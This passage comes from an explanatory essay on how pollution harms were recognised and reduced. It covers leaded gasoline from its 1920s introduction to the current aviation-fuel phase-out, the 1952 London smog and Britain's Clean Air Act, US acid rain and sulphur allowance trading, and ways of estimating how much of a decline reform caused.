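Alcohol was not obviously too expensive. The Ford Motor Company, GM's main rival, told a government adviser that producers could reportedly make it for 10 to 20 cents a gallon. At that price, the alcohol in a gallon of blended fuel would have cost 1 to 4 cents, partly offset by the gasoline it replaced. Supply was a bigger difficulty. Midgley's figures imply a market of about 6 billion gallons a year, so even a 10 percent blend would have required 600 million gallons of alcohol. Lead was more convenient, and GM and its partners controlled it, whereas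 any distiller could make alcohol.

### The refinery deaths and the 1925 conference

In October 1922, the chemist William Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust from leaded gasoline would probably collect along busy streets. According to Rosner and Markowitz's *A 'Gift of God'?*, a senior official at the Service opposed an investigation because it might take a year, and suggested relying on the industry for data. When the Surgeon General asked about the health effects, Midgley replied that nobody had collected any experimental data. Leaded gasoline went on sale in February 1923.

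GM then paid the federal Bureau of Mines to expose animals to exhaust from leaded gasoline. The companies renegotiated the contract twice, and by August 1924 the Bureau needed Ethyl's approval to publish its results.

That October, workers at Standard Oil's plant in Bayway, New Jersey, began to hallucinate and became violent. Rosner and Markowitz report that 5 of the 49 people making tetraethyl lead there died and 35 others fell seriously ill, while Kovarik puts the deaths at seven. Others had already died at GM's and DuPont's plants. Midgley blamed careless workers and washed his hands in tetraethyl lead in front of reporters, though he had taken a long holiday the year before to recover from lead poisoning. New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned sales of leaded gasoline. The Bureau of Mines quickly published its findings, which described the danger of lead building up in the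 streets as "seemingly remote".

The deaths showed that concentrated tetraethyl lead was dangerous to make, but not that exhaust was dangerous to breathe, since gasoline contained less than one part in a thousand of the additive. The Surgeon General called a conference on that question for 20 May 1925. Frank Howard, who represented Ethyl, called the additive an "apparent gift of God" that would save petroleum. Alice Hamilton, a physician at Harvard and a leading expert on lead poisoning, replied that one might control conditions inside a factory but not across a country. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that the poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded gasoline would be in "nearly universal use" before the public and the government noticed.

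Ethyl suspended sales while a committee of university scientists investigated. The committee examined 252 men in Ohio:

- 77 drivers who had used leaded gasoline for about two years, and 36 who had used unleaded
- 57 garage and filling-station workers who handled leaded gasoline, and 21 who handled unleaded
- 61 men from factories with heavy exposure to lead dust

In January 1926 the committee reported that there were "no good grounds" for a ban at that time. It had studied only adult men, and for too short a time to detect the effects of a poison that accumulates. Its members knew this, warned that longer exposure might cause chronic disease, and urged Congress to fund further research, but the government never carried out the studies. Sales resumed, and for most of the next fifty years about 90 percent of American gasoline contained lead.

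*The Market-based Lead Phasedown* (Newell and Rogers, 2003) says that refiners used lead partly because people didn't know its dangers. Most motorists may not have known, but Ethyl's owners had heard the warnings several times before 1926.

### Kehoe's rule

Ethyl paid for the research instead, and its medical director, Robert Kehoe, led it. Kehoe was also a professor at the University of Cincinnati, where he headed a laboratory named after Charles Kettering, GM's research chief. He argued that people had always absorbed some lead, that the body could get rid of it, that it was harmless below a threshold, and that the public was far below that threshold. He put the threshold for adults at 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood.

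*Kehoe's rule* was that leaded gasoline should stay on sale until somebody proved that it harmed the public. Henderson had wanted the makers to prove it safe first. Governments treat many products the way Kehoe proposed, and banning things on suspicion has drawbacks too. But his rule protects people only if somebody independent is looking for the harm.

For about forty years, hardly anyone independent of the industry studied the health effects of lead. One Public Health Service official called it "extremely unusual" for a single small group to do all the research. The tobacco companies also paid for research, but they could not stop Doll and Hill from publishing theirs. When the physician Randolph Byers found in 1943 that 20 children who had survived lead poisoning had behaviour problems, lead industry officials offered him funding and, after he refused, threatened to sue.

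### Patterson and the meaning of "normal"

Kehoe found lead in everyone he tested and concluded that it was natural. But he would have found the same thing if everyone had been polluted. To tell these explanations apart, somebody had to find out how much lead there had been before industry.

Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, discovered the extent of lead pollution more or less by accident. He was trying to work out the age of the Earth from the lead that forms when uranium decays, but his samples kept picking up lead from the air, the water and even his own hair. After building a laboratory clean enough to keep it out, he realised that earlier researchers had mistaken contamination for the natural level. In a 1965 paper he estimated that the air of the northern hemisphere contained about 1,000 times its natural amount of lead. He wrote that the average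 American was suffering "severe chronic lead insult".

Kehoe reviewed the paper before publication. He called Patterson "woefully ignorant" but recommended publishing it so that others could demolish it. Both men testified before a Senate committee in 1966. Patterson lost research funding, and university board members who worked for oil companies pressed for his dismissal. With other funding, he later showed that old layers of Arctic ice contained far less lead than recent ones.

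Patterson had shown that typical lead exposure was unnatural, but he had not measured its effects on people. The safety margin was narrow, though. Federal judges later noted that everyone tested had 10 to 40 micrograms of lead per 100 grams of blood, and that symptoms of poisoning appeared at 80 to 100, or sometimes at 50 to 60. So people whom Kehoe considered normal had between an eighth and half of the 80 micrograms that could make others visibly ill.

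### Teeth and blood

A blood test mostly reflects lead exposure over the past few weeks, so a child who swallowed or breathed a lot of lead at age two may have an ordinary result at age seven. Teeth, however, store lead for years. In the 1970s Herbert Needleman, a psychiatrist and paediatrician, and his colleagues collected schoolchildren's shed baby teeth (about 2,500, according to Kovarik) and measured the lead in the dentine, the hard tissue under the enamel.

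In *Deficits in psychologic and classroom performance of children with elevated dentine lead* (1979), Needleman's team compared 58 children who had high levels of lead in their teeth with 100 who had low levels. None of them had been diagnosed with lead poisoning. The high-lead children scored about four and a half points lower on average on an intelligence test, and did worse on tests of attention and of understanding speech. Their teachers, who didn't know the lead results, rated them less favourably on nine of 11 kinds of classroom behaviour, according to The Pump Handle, a public health blog.

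Fisher's objection to the smoking studies also applies here. Poorer children often live in old houses with lead paint and may do worse at school for other reasons. The researchers checked 39 other variables, including the parents' intelligence, and none explained the gap. But the gap was small, so a hidden cause was much harder to rule out than it was for the ninefold difference in lung cancer. The conclusion became much more secure when researchers in other countries got similar results.

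In 1982, a scientist working with the lead industry accused Needleman of manipulating his data. Advisers to the EPA eventually dismissed the charge. In 1991, Needleman faced a second inquiry, through the National Institutes of Health. Kovarik traces this inquiry to a law firm that represented Ethyl. The inquiry also cleared Needleman, but he asked how such an experience would affect younger scientists considering studying a commercial product.

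The national blood survey of 1976–80 took place just as lead was coming out of gasoline, so researchers could compare changes in gasoline lead and blood lead. Joseph Annest and colleagues reported the results in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and the Cry Wolf Project (1983) summarises them as a 50 percent fall in gasoline lead and a 37 percent fall in blood lead. If nothing else had changed and blood lead moved in proportion, gasoline would have been the source of 37/50, or about three-quarters, of the lead in people's blood. That is probably too high, because food manufacturers were also using less lead solder in cans. Still, the results were hard to reconcile with the industry's claim that exhaust added very little.

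### Why the carmakers changed sides

The Clean Air Act of 1970 required new cars to emit 90 percent less carbon monoxide, nitrogen oxides and unburned fuel, but it set no such requirement for lead. GM thought the best way to comply was a *catalytic converter*, a device in the exhaust system with a thin coating of platinum. As hot exhaust passes over the platinum, carbon monoxide and unburned fuel react with oxygen to form carbon dioxide and water. Lead coats the platinum and stops the reaction, so a few tankfuls of leaded gasoline can ruin a converter.

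GM, which had brought lead into gasoline, had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962. It now needed unleaded gasoline, and the additive makers lost their most powerful ally. The EPA required larger filling stations to offer unleaded gasoline from July 1974, and most new cars from the 1975 model year needed it. Those cars had narrow filler openings that a leaded nozzle wouldn't fit. As drivers scrapped their old cars, demand for leaded gasoline shrank.

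The correction was partly lucky, because the converter rule would eventually have removed most of the lead even if nobody had proved it harmful. If engineers had found an equally good converter that tolerated lead, the case against lead would have had to rest on health alone.

### The 1976 ruling

The EPA also tried to limit lead for health reasons. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sued the agency in 1972 to make it act, as the group recounts in *Getting the Lead Out of Gasoline Around the Globe*. In October 1973 a court gave the agency 30 days to decide. A month later the EPA ordered refiners to cut the average lead content from about 2 grams per gallon to 0.5 over five years.

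Ethyl, DuPont and others sued, and in December 1974 a three-judge appeals panel threw out the limits. The full D.C. Circuit restored them by five votes to four in *Ethyl Corporation, Petitioner, v. Environmental Protection Agency, Respondent* (1976). The main question was how to read the Clean Air Act, which let the agency regulate any fuel additive whose emissions "will endanger the public health". The companies argued that this required proof of actual harm from gasoline alone. The majority held that a significant risk was enough, because a person can be in danger without yet being hurt.

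The judges also rejected the demand to consider gasoline in isolation. Suppose harm begins at 40 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood, and a child has 30 from food and paint and 15 from exhaust. Neither source alone would harm the child, so a regulator who had to judge each one separately could never act on either.

The ruling ended Kehoe's rule in American law three years before Needleman's tooth study and seven years before the blood survey results were published. Regulators had acted on a risk before the best evidence arrived. This supports Short's objection to Wildavsky, since the success depended partly on anticipating harm and not just on learning from harm already seen.

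### The attempt to relax the limits

The agency postponed its first binding limits until October 1979 and then gave small refineries much looser ones. The limits applied to the average across all gasoline, leaded and unleaded, so a refiner could meet them by selling more unleaded without taking any lead out of its leaded fuel. Even so, lead in gasoline had fallen by about 80 percent by the early 1980s, mostly because new cars were replacing old ones.

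In August 1981 the Reagan administration announced a review of the limits, and everyone expected it to relax them. Additive makers argued that lead was disappearing anyway, and small refiners said they could not afford the equipment to replace it. Health officials and environmental groups objected. Loeb's *Leading the Charge* finds the refiners' response most surprising, because many who had opposed regulation since the 1920s now opposed the White House's effort to weaken it.

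Newell and Rogers explain that several large companies had already bought the equipment to make high-octane gasoline with little lead. If the government dropped the limits, they would have wasted that investment, while their small competitors kept using a cheap additive. In October 1982 the EPA tightened the rules, setting a limit of 1.1 grams of lead per gallon of leaded gasoline and phasing out most of the special treatment for small refineries by mid-1983.

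In a 1985 analysis, the agency then estimated that going down to 0.1 grams would cost refiners roughly $600 million in 1986. It estimated the benefits at about three times as much, even without counting lower blood pressure in adults, the largest and least certain item. The counted benefits included better health for children and savings on car maintenance, because lead corroded spark plugs and exhausts. The White House budget office supported the rule, and the limit fell to 0.5 grams in July 1985 and 0.1 in January 1986.

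### How lead credits worked

To make the limits easier to meet, the EPA let refineries trade from late 1982. A refinery that used less lead than its limit allowed could sell the difference to one that used more, provided that the two together met the limit. Suppose two refineries faced the limit of 1.1 grams per gallon in the same three months:

| | Large refinery | Small refinery | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
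| Leaded gasoline (million gallons) | 100 | 50 | 150 |
| Lead allowed (million grams) | 110 | 55 | 165 |
| Lead used (million grams) | 80 | 85 | 165 |
| Credits (million grams) | Sells 30 | Buys 30 | 0 |

Suppose removing a gram of lead costs the large refinery 1 cent and the small one 4 cents. Without trading, the small refinery would have to spend $1.2 million to remove 30 million grams. With trading, the large refinery removes them for $300,000 and sells the credits to the small one at 2 cents each, or $600,000 in total. The small refinery saves $600,000, the large one makes a profit of $300,000, and the total amount of lead is the same.

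In 1985 refiners could also save credits for later, which gave them a reason to cut lead early. A refiner that made 100 million gallons with 0.3 grams of lead per gallon, when the limit was 0.5, could bank 20 million grams and use them until the end of 1987.

Newell and Rogers estimate that trading and banking lead credits saved hundreds of millions of dollars compared with similar rules without them. They also think the system probably led to more violations and made enforcement harder. Only the falling limits removed lead, but the credits gave small refiners a way to comply, which made the tighter limits easier to pass.

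### The end of leaded gasoline for cars

The United States banned the last leaded gasoline for road vehicles from January 1996. By then, average blood lead in young children had dropped from 16.5 micrograms per decilitre in the mid-1970s to 3.6.

Poorer countries mostly switched later, though they didn't have to repeat the research or invent new fuels. A partnership of governments, companies and campaign groups, formed in 2002 and led by the UN Environment Programme, helped more than 80 of them to switch. The change threatened suppliers' sales, and in 2010 the chemical company Innospec pleaded guilty in a British court to bribing Indonesian officials to keep buying tetraethyl lead. In 2011, UN News' *Phase-out of leaded petrol brings huge health and cost benefits* listed six countries that still used leaded petrol and were expected to stop within a year or two. *A century of tragedy* (Kovarik,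 2021) reports that Algeria was the last country to end sales for cars, in 2021.

### Lead in aviation fuel

Small aircraft with piston engines still burn leaded fuel. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Transition Plan to Unleaded Aviation Gasoline* (2026) estimates that they used 180 million gallons in 2023. At about 2 grams per gallon, that is under 400 tonnes of lead, or roughly 0.2 percent of what American gasoline contained when lead use peaked in the 1970s. This lead matters most to people who live or work near small airports.

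The EPA formally found in 2023 that emissions from leaded aviation fuel endanger public health. In 2024 Congress set a target of ending use of the fuel by the end of 2030, and by 2032 in Alaska, but it also told airports to keep selling it until a suitable replacement is available. Three high-octane unleaded fuels are competing to replace it. One, G100UL, won approval in 2022 and is on sale at some airports, according to General Aviation News (2026). The FAA has concluded that no unleaded fuel can directly replace the leaded one in every aircraft, and it does not yet know whether pilots can safely mix the three.

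The agency's deputy administrator has called the schedule aggressive (Ryan 2026, *FAA Plans Updated Unleaded Avgas Roadmap*). Federal auditors are also asking Alaskan pilots about supply and costs (Ryan 2026, *GAO Seeks Alaska Pilots’ Input on Unleaded Avgas*). So far, offering unleaded fuel hasn't been enough to end leaded sales. One San Diego airport sold more than a million gallons of leaded fuel in two years although it also stocked unleaded (Walsh 2026, *San Diego Airport Tops U.S. in Leaded Avgas Sales*).

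Cars switched faster partly because new models could not use leaded gasoline and drivers replaced the old ones within a decade or two. Small aircraft stay in use much longer, and they have no device like the catalytic converter to give their makers a reason of their own to get rid of lead.

### The four dates

| | Year | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| First credible warning | 1925 | Hamilton and Henderson at the federal conference |
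| Accepted proof | 1973 | The EPA concludes that lead from cars endangers health |
| First effective measure | 1975 | New American cars need unleaded gasoline |
| Harm halved | Between 1980 and 1991 | Average blood lead in the United States, compared with 1976 |

On these dates the delay was 50 years, longer than for injuries at work, road deaths or smoking. The first date is the most debatable, because Hamilton and Henderson were predicting harm from what they knew about lead, and nobody had yet measured it in the public. If Patterson's 1965 paper counts as the first warning, the delay was only ten years. But Ethyl paid for most of the research during the forty years between those two warnings.

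The date of accepted proof could also be set later. The EPA concluded in 1973 that lead posed a significant risk, but scientists did not broadly agree until the 1980s that ordinary levels of lead harmed children. By that stricter standard, the first effective measure came before the proof.

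## Smoke and acid rain: from the 1952 London smog to emissions trading

Anyone in London could see and smell coal smoke, unlike the lead in car exhaust. Edward I issued a proclamation against burning "sea coal" in 1306, according to The Victorian Web. In *Fumifugium*, a 1661 pamphlet about the city's air, the diarist John Evelyn complained that smoke "fouls our clothes, and corrupts the waters", as quoted in London Museum's *City of smoke*. Londoners kept heating their homes with coal for another three centuries.

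### Why the early smoke laws failed

Parliament passed smoke laws from the 1840s onwards, but they offered little protection. History & Policy, a website where historians write about policy, attributes this to several flaws, including an ambiguous clause on the "best practicable means" of preventing smoke. A factory owner could argue that nothing more was practicable.

William Deedes, a junior housing minister, described two other weaknesses in the law to the House of Commons (Hansard, 1955). The law did not ban smoke itself, so officials had to prove that a particular chimney was causing a nuisance. It also did little about homes, which produced nearly half of Britain's smoke. If 300 houses in a street each burned a coal fire, together they could blacken the air, but no official could show that any one of them was to blame.

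### Five days in December 1952

On 5 December 1952, a layer of warm air lay over the cold air in London. This *temperature inversion* kept smoke near the ground instead of letting it rise and disperse (National Centre for Atmospheric Science). People burned more coal because the weather was bitterly cold. Smoke rose from 490 micrograms per cubic metre on 4 December to 4,460 on 7 and 8 December, according to the Mayor of London's *70 years since the great London smog* (2022). The current legal limit for particles is a daily average of 50.

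*The Big Smoke* (Berridge and Taylor, 2005) collects witnesses' memories of the smog. Donald Acheson, then a doctor at the Middlesex Hospital, got lost on an errand to a street 400 yards away. Soot settled so thickly in the hospital's washbasins that he could write his name in it. Patients gasping for breath filled every bed, and the mortuary ran out of space.

Newspapers mostly covered stranded buses, cancelled sports fixtures and the deaths of prize cattle at an agricultural show. Roy Parker, then a student, saw his father struggling to breathe that weekend but didn't grasp how serious the smog was. All the men in his family had bad chests, and, he said, "there weren't bodies in the street". Six weeks later, London's chief medical officer reported 445 excess deaths for a single week. The General Register Office didn't publish its estimate of about 4,000 until ten weeks after the smog.

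### Influenza or smoke?

*Excess deaths* are the deaths in a period minus the number that would normally have occurred. The normal number is a matter of judgement. One simple choice is the number of deaths in the same weeks of the previous year.

The official estimates of smog deaths stopped at 20 December, but Greater London had 8,275 more deaths between 21 December and the end of February than in the same period a year earlier. The Ministry of Health suggested that influenza had caused these extra deaths. In 2001 the researchers Michelle Bell and Devra Davis disagreed and put the smog's toll at about 12,000 within three months, as Raloff reports. That is roughly the original 4,000 plus the later 8,275.

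Bell and Davis later tested the influenza explanation by estimating how many people the disease could have killed:

influenza deaths = population × share infected × share of the infected who die

In one large London medical practice, 6 percent of patients caught influenza that winter, and about 0.2 percent of influenza cases were fatal. At those rates, influenza would have killed about 1,030 of Greater London's roughly 8.6 million people, which leaves more than 7,000 of the 8,275 deaths unexplained. To cause all of them, influenza would have had to infect four times as many people and kill twice as large a share of those infected.

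Influenza can't explain most of the later deaths, but the five days of smog may not have killed all 12,000 people. That total includes the influenza deaths, and the winter used for comparison had no epidemic, which makes the excess look larger. Smoke also stayed above its usual level through January, so some people probably died from ordinary winter pollution. Such deaths occurred long before 1952, and *London Fog* (Hanlon, 2018) attributes at least one in 200 deaths in London between 1866 and 1965 to the short-term effects of polluted fogs.

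### The Beaver Committee and the Clean Air Act

For nearly six months, Harold Macmillan, the housing minister, resisted calls for an inquiry. Parker, who later became a professor of social policy, told Berridge and Taylor's seminar that Macmillan was preoccupied with a promise to build 300,000 houses, and that his ministry had only one civil servant working on air pollution. The Conservatives also feared that voters would resent interference with their coal fires. About 12 million grates could not burn smokeless fuel, and that fuel was scarce.

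According to Parker, Macmillan gave in for two reasons. Ministers feared another smog the next winter, and some powerful Conservative MPs wanted the country to depend less on coal, partly to weaken the miners' union. As with the catalytic converter and leaded gasoline, reform gained support from people who had other reasons to want it.

The engineer and industrialist Sir Hugh Beaver chaired the inquiry and reported in November 1954. Campaigners against smoke had been suggesting much the same measures for almost a century, according to HSJ, a magazine for health managers, but his committee gave the government an economic case. It estimated that air pollution did £250 million of damage a year, not counting illness or deaths, and that its proposals might cut smoke by 80 percent within 10 to 15 years, as the housing minister Duncan Sandys told the Commons in January 1955 (Hansard). The backbencher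 Gerald Nabarro then introduced his own bill, which he withdrew when the government promised one.

The Clean Air Act became law in July 1956. It banned dark smoke from chimneys, with exceptions for events such as lighting a furnace, and gave factories up to seven years to adapt. Local councils could declare *smoke control areas*, in which households had to burn smokeless fuel. To make this affordable, the government paid 40 percent of the approved cost of replacing a grate and the council paid at least 30 percent, leaving the household to pay no more than 30 percent.

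This solved a problem that had made the earlier laws ineffective. Officials no longer had to prove that a chimney was harming anyone, and families did not have to pay the whole cost of a change that mostly benefited their neighbours. Councils could also proceed one district at a time. The historian Stephen Mosley notes that they took longer than the expected 10 to 15 years.

The Act also came at a good time. A speaker told the Commons that new ways of using fuel allowed stricter rules "than would have been practicable as little as a decade or two ago" (Hansard, 1956). Many households would have switched to gas and electricity anyway, because both were more convenient than carrying coal and clearing out ash. The Mayor of London's history reports that smoke and sulphur dioxide fell dramatically from the mid-1960s, and attributes the fall to cleaner fuels, the closure or relocation of power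 stations, and the decline of heavy industry.

Sulphur dioxide fell even though the Act was not designed to reduce it. Deedes had called sulphur gases perhaps the most harmful form of pollution, but said that no law could deal with them until engineers found a practical way to remove them. Households that gave up coal, whether because of the Act or for convenience, stopped emitting both smoke and sulphur dioxide.

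### How tall chimneys moved the damage

Power stations still burned coal, and governments encouraged them to release the sulphur higher up. Britain's Clean Air Act of 1968 introduced the principle of using tall chimneys, according to Enviropedia's *Clean Air Acts*. In the United States, electricity companies built more than 400 tall chimneys, many over 500 feet high, to meet the local air-quality standards of the 1970s. Schmalensee and Stavins (2012), in *The SO2 Allowance Trading System*, explain that this policy largely caused acid rain.

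A tall chimney dilutes sulphur dioxide near the power station but doesn't destroy it. As the gas travels, it reacts with oxygen and water to form sulphuric acid, which falls tens or hundreds of miles away in rain, snow or dry particles. A drop of one unit on the pH scale means ten times as much acid. Clean rain has a pH of about 5.6. In the worst-affected parts of Scandinavia and the north-eastern United States, rain averaged about 4.3, making it roughly 20 times as acidic.

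Limestone in the ground neutralises the acid, but much of Norway and Sweden lies on granite, which neutralises very little. There the acid washed aluminium out of the soil and into lakes, where it damaged the gills of fish. The water in a dying lake could look very clear, so a visitor might not notice anything wrong.

Swedish researchers had been collecting and analysing rain since the 1940s, and extended their network across much of western Europe in the 1950s. In 1967 the soil scientist Svante Odén used these records to show that rain had become more acidic over a widening area. He compared the measurements with the movement of air and traced much of the acid to industry in Britain and central Europe. He published his warning in a national newspaper, describing the pollution as a kind of chemical war between countries.

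The polluting countries could argue that acid falling in Sweden might come from Swedish chimneys, so eleven countries ran a joint study through the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development between 1972 and 1977. Researchers combined records of each country's emissions with wind data and measurements from aircraft and ground stations. They concluded that most of the sulphur falling on Norway and Sweden came from abroad.

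### A decade of failed bills

American politicians faced a similar conflict between regions. Much of the sulphur came from coal-fired power stations in the Midwest, while much of the damage occurred in New York and New England. Midwestern electricity customers would have to pay for emissions cuts that benefited people hundreds of miles away. Members of Congress introduced dozens of acid rain bills in the 1980s, and none passed.

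Each way of cutting emissions had opponents. If power stations switched to low-sulphur coal, miners in Appalachia and the Midwest would lose their jobs. Installing *scrubbers*, which remove sulphur from the exhaust gas, would let power stations keep buying local coal but cost them much more. A 1983 House bill would have required scrubbers at the 50 largest sources and spread the cost through a nationwide charge on electricity, which annoyed states that had already paid for cleaner power. The Reagan administration called for more research, even after a National Academy of Sciences panel concluded in 1983 that cutting emissions in the eastern United States would reduce acid deposition roughly in proportion.

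Two powerful Democrats also stood in the way. Robert Byrd, the party's Senate leader, represented the coal state of West Virginia. John Dingell of Michigan chaired the House committee that handled clean air bills and protected the car industry from stricter exhaust limits. In January 1989 George Mitchell of Maine, a longtime supporter of acid rain controls, replaced Byrd as Senate leader. President George H. W. Bush, who had promised action during his campaign, took office the same month. The following year the Senate passed the Clean Air Act Amendments by 89 votes to 11, and the House by 401 to 21.

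### How the sulphur market worked

The 1990 law aimed to cut annual sulphur dioxide emissions by 10 million tons from their 1980 level. It let electricity companies decide where and how to make the cuts:

1. **A falling cap.** From 1995 the limits applied to the 263 most polluting coal-fired generating units. From 2000 they covered about 3,200 units, with a total cap of 8.95 million tons a year, half the 1980 level.
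2. **Allowances.** The government gave each plant a number of allowances, free of charge, and each one permitted a ton of emissions. A company could use them, sell them or save them for later years.
3. **Monitors.** Instruments in the chimneys measured emissions continuously, so officials did not have to rely on a company's estimate.
4. **Automatic penalties.** At the end of the year, each plant had to hand over one allowance per ton. For every ton it could not cover, it owed a $2,000 fine and an allowance from the following year.

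An allowance cost $273 in the EPA's 2004 auction, so breaking the rules cost more than seven times as much as following them. Compliance was nearly 100 percent. Congress could also distribute the free allowances among reluctant states without weakening the cap.

As with lead credits, the savings came from differences in cost between plants. Suppose one large plant can switch to low-sulphur coal at a cost of $150 for each ton of emissions avoided, while a smaller one would need a scrubber, at $500 a ton. Each receives enough allowances for half its emissions:

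| | Large plant | Small plant | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions before (tons) | 100,000 | 40,000 | 140,000 |
| Allowances received | 50,000 | 20,000 | 70,000 |
| Cost if each cuts its own emissions by half | $7.5 million | $10 million | $17.5 million |
| Tons cut with trading | 70,000 | 0 | 70,000 |
| Cost of those cuts | $10.5 million | 0 | $10.5 million |
| Allowances traded at $300 each | Earns $6 million | Pays $6 million | 0 |
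| Final cost with trading | $4.5 million | $6 million | $10.5 million |

Total emissions are the same either way, but people living near the small plant get no cleaner air. Critics worried that trading would concentrate pollution in certain places. Schmalensee and Stavins report that trading did not create significant hot spots. They also cite estimates that the programme cost between 15 and 90 percent less than various forms of conventional regulation. The range is wide because the savings depend on which rules Congress would have chosen instead.

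### Cheaper than expected, and for a different benefit

Power plants emitted 15.9 million tons of sulphur dioxide in 1990 and 10.2 million in 2004, a fall of 36 percent, even though they generated 25 percent more electricity from coal. Emissions reached the long-term target in 2007 and fell to 5.1 million tons by 2010. Before the law passed, forecasts of its annual cost ran as high as about $6 billion. Schmalensee and Stavins give later estimates of $0.5 billion to $2 billion.

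Part of the saving was luck. Congress had deregulated the railways between 1976 and 1980, and the average cost of shipping low-sulphur coal from Wyoming and Montana to the Midwest fell by more than half between 1979 and 1993. Some plants would have switched to that coal without any acid rain law. Schmalensee and Stavins attribute about a third of the early reductions to the railways and two-thirds to the trading programme.

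The programme's largest benefit was better human health, which Congress had not been aiming for. Sulphur dioxide also forms fine particles that people breathe deep into their lungs, and much of the evidence that these particles kill people appeared after 1990. Schmalensee and Stavins, who conclude that the government did "the right thing for the wrong reason", put the programme's benefits at $59 billion to $116 billion a year. Only about $0.5 billion of that came from healthier lakes and forests. They attribute more than 95 percent of the total to better health, although their table implies about 90 percent. Most of the total depends on the dollar value given to each life saved, but the health benefits would exceed the costs even if that value were far too high.

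Acid rain is an imperfect example of learning from feedback. Congress acted because lakes were dying, and they recovered much more slowly than scientists had expected. The law also happened to reduce a more serious harm, from fine particles, that Congress had barely considered. If those particles had come from a different pollutant, the law would have done little about them.

### After the market collapsed

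When the health evidence arrived, the EPA could not lower the cap, because the 1990 law gave it no power to do so. In 2005 the George W. Bush administration tried to tighten the limits through a separate rule, and allowance prices rose above $1,200. In 2008 a federal appeals court threw the rule out, partly because unlimited trading between states did not ensure that each state stopped polluting its neighbours. The price fell from $315 to $115 in one day. The replacement rule set limits for each state and restricted trading between them, which removed most of the demand for the old allowances, and by 2012 an allowance cost 56 cents.

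Emissions kept falling as other rules took effect and cheap natural gas replaced coal. EPA's *Latest Emission Comparisons & Pollution Controls* reports a further 7 percent drop in 2024. In 2025, emissions rose 18 percent, from about 597,000 tons to 705,000, according to *Air pollution spikes as Trump doubles down on coal power* (Reilly, 2026). Emissions were still about 96 percent below the 1990 level, but the percentage increase was among the largest in at least 25 years.

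Before the EPA repealed its newer limits on toxic emissions in February 2026, President Trump had exempted 71 coal plants from them, as NRDC's *Coal Pollution Spikes After Trump's Free Pass to Pollute* recounts. Sulphur dioxide emissions at those plants rose by 24 percent, according to an NRDC analysis summarised in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Power Plant Pollution Rose Last Year, Green Group Analysis Finds* (2026). NRDC acknowledges that the increase may not be directly related to the limits. A simpler explanation is that power companies burned more coal and less gas, which contains hardly any sulphur. Carbon dioxide emissions rose by only 4 percent, which fits that explanation.

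The acid rain programme still exists, and its fine rises with inflation. PolicyRisk's *EPA Hikes Fines for Polluting Power Plants* (2025) gives the fine as about $5,053 per excess ton for 2025 and $5,200 for 2026. But the national cap is still 8.95 million tons, more than twelve times what the plants emitted in 2025, so the fine does almost nothing to prevent emissions from rising.

### The four dates

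| | First credible warning | Accepted proof | First effective measure | Harm halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal smoke in London | 1880 | 1954 | 1956 | By about 1970 |
| Acid rain in the US | 1967 | 1983 | 1995 | 2007 |

On these dates, the delay after the first credible warning was 76 years for London's smoke and 28 for acid rain. The London warning was a pamphlet by Rollo Russell, who used the city's weekly death returns to argue that fogs were killing people. Evelyn had blamed smoke for lung disease more than two centuries earlier, but he had no way to compare deaths in smoky and clear weeks. If the London delay is counted instead from the official estimate published after the 1952 smog, it was only three years.

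For acid rain, the delay would be 21 years if counted from 1974, when American scientists reported in a leading journal that rain across the north-east had become acidic. The last date refers to power-plant emissions compared with their 1980 level. Many lakes took much longer to recover, because decades of acid rain had stripped the surrounding soil of the minerals that neutralise acid.

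## Working out how much of the fall was due to reform

Sulphur dioxide from American power plants would have fallen somewhat without an acid rain law, because cheaper rail freight was already bringing low-sulphur coal to the Midwest. Every correction has rival explanations like this one. The common ones are:

- The harm was already falling, for reasons that would have continued anyway.
- People moved from dangerous jobs to safer ones.
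- The population changed. Teenage drivers crash more than middle-aged ones, for example, so deaths per mile fall as a large generation grows up.
- Doctors got better at saving injured people.
- Firms adopted a safer technology because it was cheaper or more productive.
- Legislators acted after an unusually bad year, and a more normal year followed.

The rate of deaths at work can fall a lot when workers move into less dangerous jobs. Suppose 40 percent of workers have dangerous jobs, where 50 in every 100,000 are killed each year, and the rest have jobs where 5 are. The overall rate is 23 per 100,000. If the share in dangerous jobs drops to 15 percent, the overall rate falls to about 12, even though no job has become safer.

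In the United States, though, the movement of workers out of mining cannot explain much of the decline. About 3,300 miners died each year in 1911–15, compared with about 23,000 deaths in all industries in 1913. If every miner had moved to a job with no risk, the national workplace death rate would have fallen only from 61 to about 52 per 100,000. Movement out of farming, railways and factories must have lowered the rate further, but the death rate also fell steeply among those who stayed in mining.

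### Before and after

The simplest method compares the years before a law with the years after it. On this test the Coal Mine Health and Safety Act of 1969 looks very successful, since the death rate in coal mining halved between 1966–70 and 1971–75. But injuries had been falling for decades, as figures from Aldrich show:

| Injuries per million hours worked | 1926 | 1931 | 1939 | 1950 | 1960 | 1970 |
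|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal mining | | 89.9 | 69.5 | 53.3 | 43.4 | 42.6 |
| Manufacturing | 24.2 | 18.9 | 14.9 | 14.7 | 12.0 | 15.2 |

The injury rate in manufacturing halved between 1926 and 1960, before OSHA existed. Crediting OSHA with the fall after 1970 therefore requires explaining why the earlier decline would not have resumed without OSHA once the 1960s boom ended.

The evidence for the coal act is stronger by this comparison. From 1931 to 1970 the injury rate in coal mining fell by about 1.9 percent a year, which would be only 9 percent over five years. Deaths need not follow the same trend as injuries, but their 50 percent drop was much larger. The Farmington explosion of 1968 raised the death toll for the five-year "before" period, but its 78 victims were a small share of the more than 1,000 coal miners who died in that period. Surface mines, which are much safer than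 underground ones, were also producing a growing share of the coal. The act probably caused much of the drop, but this method can't measure how much.

Another mining law passed in 1977, and the CDC reports that deaths in metal and other non-coal mines fell by 33 percent between 1976–80 and 1981–85. This second fall slightly supports the view that the laws reduced deaths, but American metal mining also shrank in the early 1980s, so fewer people were at risk.

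The CDC also calculated that if workers in 1997 had faced the risks of 1933, about 40,000 more of them would have died that year. That figure reflects the whole fall in risk, whether or not reform caused it. It relies on the National Safety Council's death rate for 1933. If the Council overstated that rate as much as it did the rate for 1990, the figure is closer to 22,000.

### Splitting the fall in road deaths

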